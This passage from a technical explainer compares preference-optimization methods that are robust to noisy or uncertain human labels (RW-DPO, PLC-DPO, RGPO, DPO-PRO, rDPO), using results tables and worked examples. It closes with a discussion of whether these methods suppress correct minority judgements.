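Cho and colleagues also checked whether the tied state reflects human disagreement. On MultiPref, its average weight was 0.081 for pairs where raters were unanimous, 0.090 where they disagreed and 0.100 where most called a tie. These averages are in the expected order, but they differ so little that the loss would treat a divided pair almost exactly like a unanimous one.

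### A reliability weight for each pair

Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, returns to the exact likelihood but replaces the common flip rate with a separate reliability, w, for every pair:

−log[ wσ(u) + (1−w)σ(−u) ]

A w of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the label uninformative, and 0 reverses it. If every w were free, minimizing the loss would reverse every label that the policy contradicts, so the method adds a penalty for moving w away from 1. The penalty levels off, so a strong enough contradiction can still fully reverse a label.

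The method divides the margins by a robust measure of their spread but doesn't subtract the average, so a label that matches the policy's ranking always keeps a weight of 1. In the language-model experiments, a label lost weight only if its margin was more than 0.85 spreads below zero. The paper's formula gives a label whose margin is four spreads below zero a weight of about 0.58 on the first pass. The pair then has almost no effect on training, but no label's weight fell far enough to reverse the label under these settings.

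These are the win rates against DPO trained on clean labels, averaged over three random seeds.

| Win rate (%) | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO did not get worse as the flip rate rose, though neither was given the rate. This may not be because they found the wrong labels. PLC-DPO placed about 11% of its weight on reversed labels, and the share of that weight on wrongly labeled pairs was 10%, 20% and 30% as the flip rate rose, exactly what chance would produce. RW-DPO was more selective, with 26% to 51% of its correction falling on wrong labels. Yet the two methods performed equally well, and both beat DPO even when no labels had been altered, so some of the benefit probably comes from restraining the policy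 in general. Smoothing alone isn't enough, though, since conservative DPO also restrains the policy and did badly.

In simulations with a simple linear model and known true preferences, RW-DPO had an average error of 0.381 when labels were flipped at random. A likelihood with one flip rate for all pairs had an error of 0.385, rDPO 0.406 and DPO 0.632. Estimating a separate reliability for each pair therefore gained very little over assuming a common rate when the flips were random. It helped much more when there were no flips, because the methods that assumed some errors then corrected labels that were already right.

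RW-DPO's proofs apply only to this linear model and to one penalty setting, which fully reverses strongly contradicted labels. They don't cover the gentler setting that Luo and colleagues used for the language model.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

If several people label each pair and the dataset records who they are, the developer can look for unreliable raters as well as unreliable labels. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, using Dawid and Skene's 1979 statistical method. They assume that every pair has a hidden true preference, which is y1, y2 or a tie. For each possible true preference, the method estimates how often each rater votes for y1, y2 or a tie. It infers the true preferences from the votes and these rates, recalculates the rates from the inferred preferences, and repeats until the estimates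 stop changing much.

One reliable rater can then outweigh two less reliable ones. Leaving ties aside, suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time votes for y1, and two who are each right 60% of the time vote for y2. If both answers were equally likely to be better before the votes, the odds that y1 is better are 9 × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1.

The paper's method, RGPO, discards inferred ties and trains on the remaining pairs with hard labels, weighting pairs more heavily when reliable raters agree on them. If all the necklace raters were equally reliable, the formula in the paper's comparison of weightings would multiply that pair's loss by 0.56, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous pair. This changes the speed of training, but the target is still infinite.

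With Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 35.6% to 38.3% and the ArenaHard score from 43.7% to 46.6%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 1.1 points but lowered the ArenaHard score by the same amount. Most of the gain came from the inferred labels, which reached 37.5% on AlpacaEval 2 without the agreement weights, compared with 35.8% for the weights alone. The inferred labels also mark 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging, so part of the benefit may come from leaving out pairs that divided annotators.

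HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each vote's position in the record as a stand-in for the rater's identity. This treats everyone whose vote appears first as one person, which they acknowledge adds noise.

The deeper problem is that the method can measure a rater's reliability only by agreement with the hidden true preference. Huang and colleagues say this preference isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer. But if the three raters who like detailed answers consistently vote for them, the method will treat those raters as unreliable and give them less influence on other pairs too, including pairs where they are right about the facts.

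### When the soft label itself is wrong

A soft label can be wrong without any flip. An AI judge may say 0.7 when the true share is 0.55 or 0.85. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, protect against this by training on the worst label within a plausible range. For a recorded label q, their method, DPO-PRO, considers every p that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρ q(1−q)

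where ρ sets the width of the range. The loss is linear in p, so the worst case is always at one end. If the policy currently favours y1, the worst label is q − √(ρq(1−q)). If it favours y2, the sign changes to plus. Either way, the method adjusts the label against the policy's current view, and the calculation costs almost nothing.

For the necklace pair with ρ at 0.1, the range runs from 0.555 to 0.845. Once the policy favours y1, it trains towards 0.555.

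| Recorded label q | Target gap, soft cross-entropy (β = 0.1) | Target gap, DPO-PRO (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 31.4 |
| 1 | no finite value | no finite value |

At this setting, any label between 0.35 and 0.65 leaves the policy at the reference model, because its range includes 0.5. A hard label gets no protection, since q(1−q) is zero. The method is therefore least useful when an overconfident judge gives probabilities close to 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels before applying the method.

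rDPO and DPO-PRO move the same label in opposite directions. At a known flip rate of 10%, rDPO turns a recorded share of 0.70 into 0.75, because random flips pull shares towards one half and the correction reverses that. DPO-PRO doesn't assume which way the error went, so it does the cautious thing and stays closer to the reference model.

In a benchmark test, Kim and colleagues treated a reward model's probabilities as the truth and added noise by mixing each probability p with 1 − p. With 20% mixing, a true 0.9 becomes 0.74. They report that DPO-PRO withstood this noise better than DPO and earlier worst-case methods. Mixing pulls every label towards one half, so an exact correction would move the labels away from one half. Any benefit must therefore come from caution rather than from recovering the true labels.

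### Do these methods discard correct minority judgements?

Most of these losses reduce the influence of labels that conflict with the policy. Such a label can come from a careless click or from a rater who was the only one to notice an invented citation.

Suppose the necklace votes contain honest disagreement but no errors, and the policy has overshot the seven-to-three split, predicting y1 with 98% confidence (u = 4). The three dissenting votes should lower that confidence. The table gives the average push on the margin over all ten votes, and a negative number means the margin narrows.

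| Loss | Average push at u = 4 |
|---|---|
| DPO | −0.28 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | −0.23 |
| ROPO, α = 6 | −0.12 |
| Exact likelihood, ε = 0.1 | −0.03 |
| Sigmoid (symmetric) | +0.01 |

The exact likelihood's pull back towards the true share is about a tenth as strong as DPO's. The sigmoid loss widens the margin further. The objection mostly doesn't apply to rDPO, because rDPO never uses the policy's prediction to decide whether a label is wrong, but it corrected less of the damage in the 2026 tests.

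A better detector can't fully solve the problem. Luo and colleagues calculate the lowest error rate any method could achieve when deciding from one vote whether a label has flipped, even given the true reward gap. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely beforehand, that rate is 1/(1 + e^|gap|). For the necklace pair it is 30%, because an honest vote for the long answer looks the same as a reversed vote for the short one. Finding every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires reward gaps of about log n or more. For 20,000 pairs, that means a gap of about 10, which corresponds to near-total agreement among raters.

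In experiments where the simulated errors affected only clear-cut pairs, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the wrong labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. With the language model, it flagged about 30% of the wrong labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones, so at least half of the flagged labels were correct. The policy's overall win rate didn't drop, though its accuracy on clean preference pairs fell slightly.

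That win rate is weak evidence against the objection. The injected errors were random, so they were unrelated to who the rater was or what they had noticed. The judge was a reward model, which would tend to favor what the majority prefers and could fail to penalize the same invented citation. Cho and colleagues tested whether PLC-DPO merely confirms its own mistakes, and found that its flip weights predicted disagreement with an independent reward model fairly well (an AUROC of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance). This shows that the flip weights aren't arbitrary, but a reward model trained on majority preferences would also disagree with a correct minority vote.

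The objection is therefore strongest where raters differ in taste or expertise, and weakest where each pair has a clear answer and most errors are slips. A developer who can't tell which situation applies could have people recheck the flagged pairs. If one label in five were wrong, about 39% of the pairs flagged at RW-DPO's detection rates would be mislabeled, roughly twice the rate in a random sample. Reviewers could then correct the slips and leave the minority votes unchanged.
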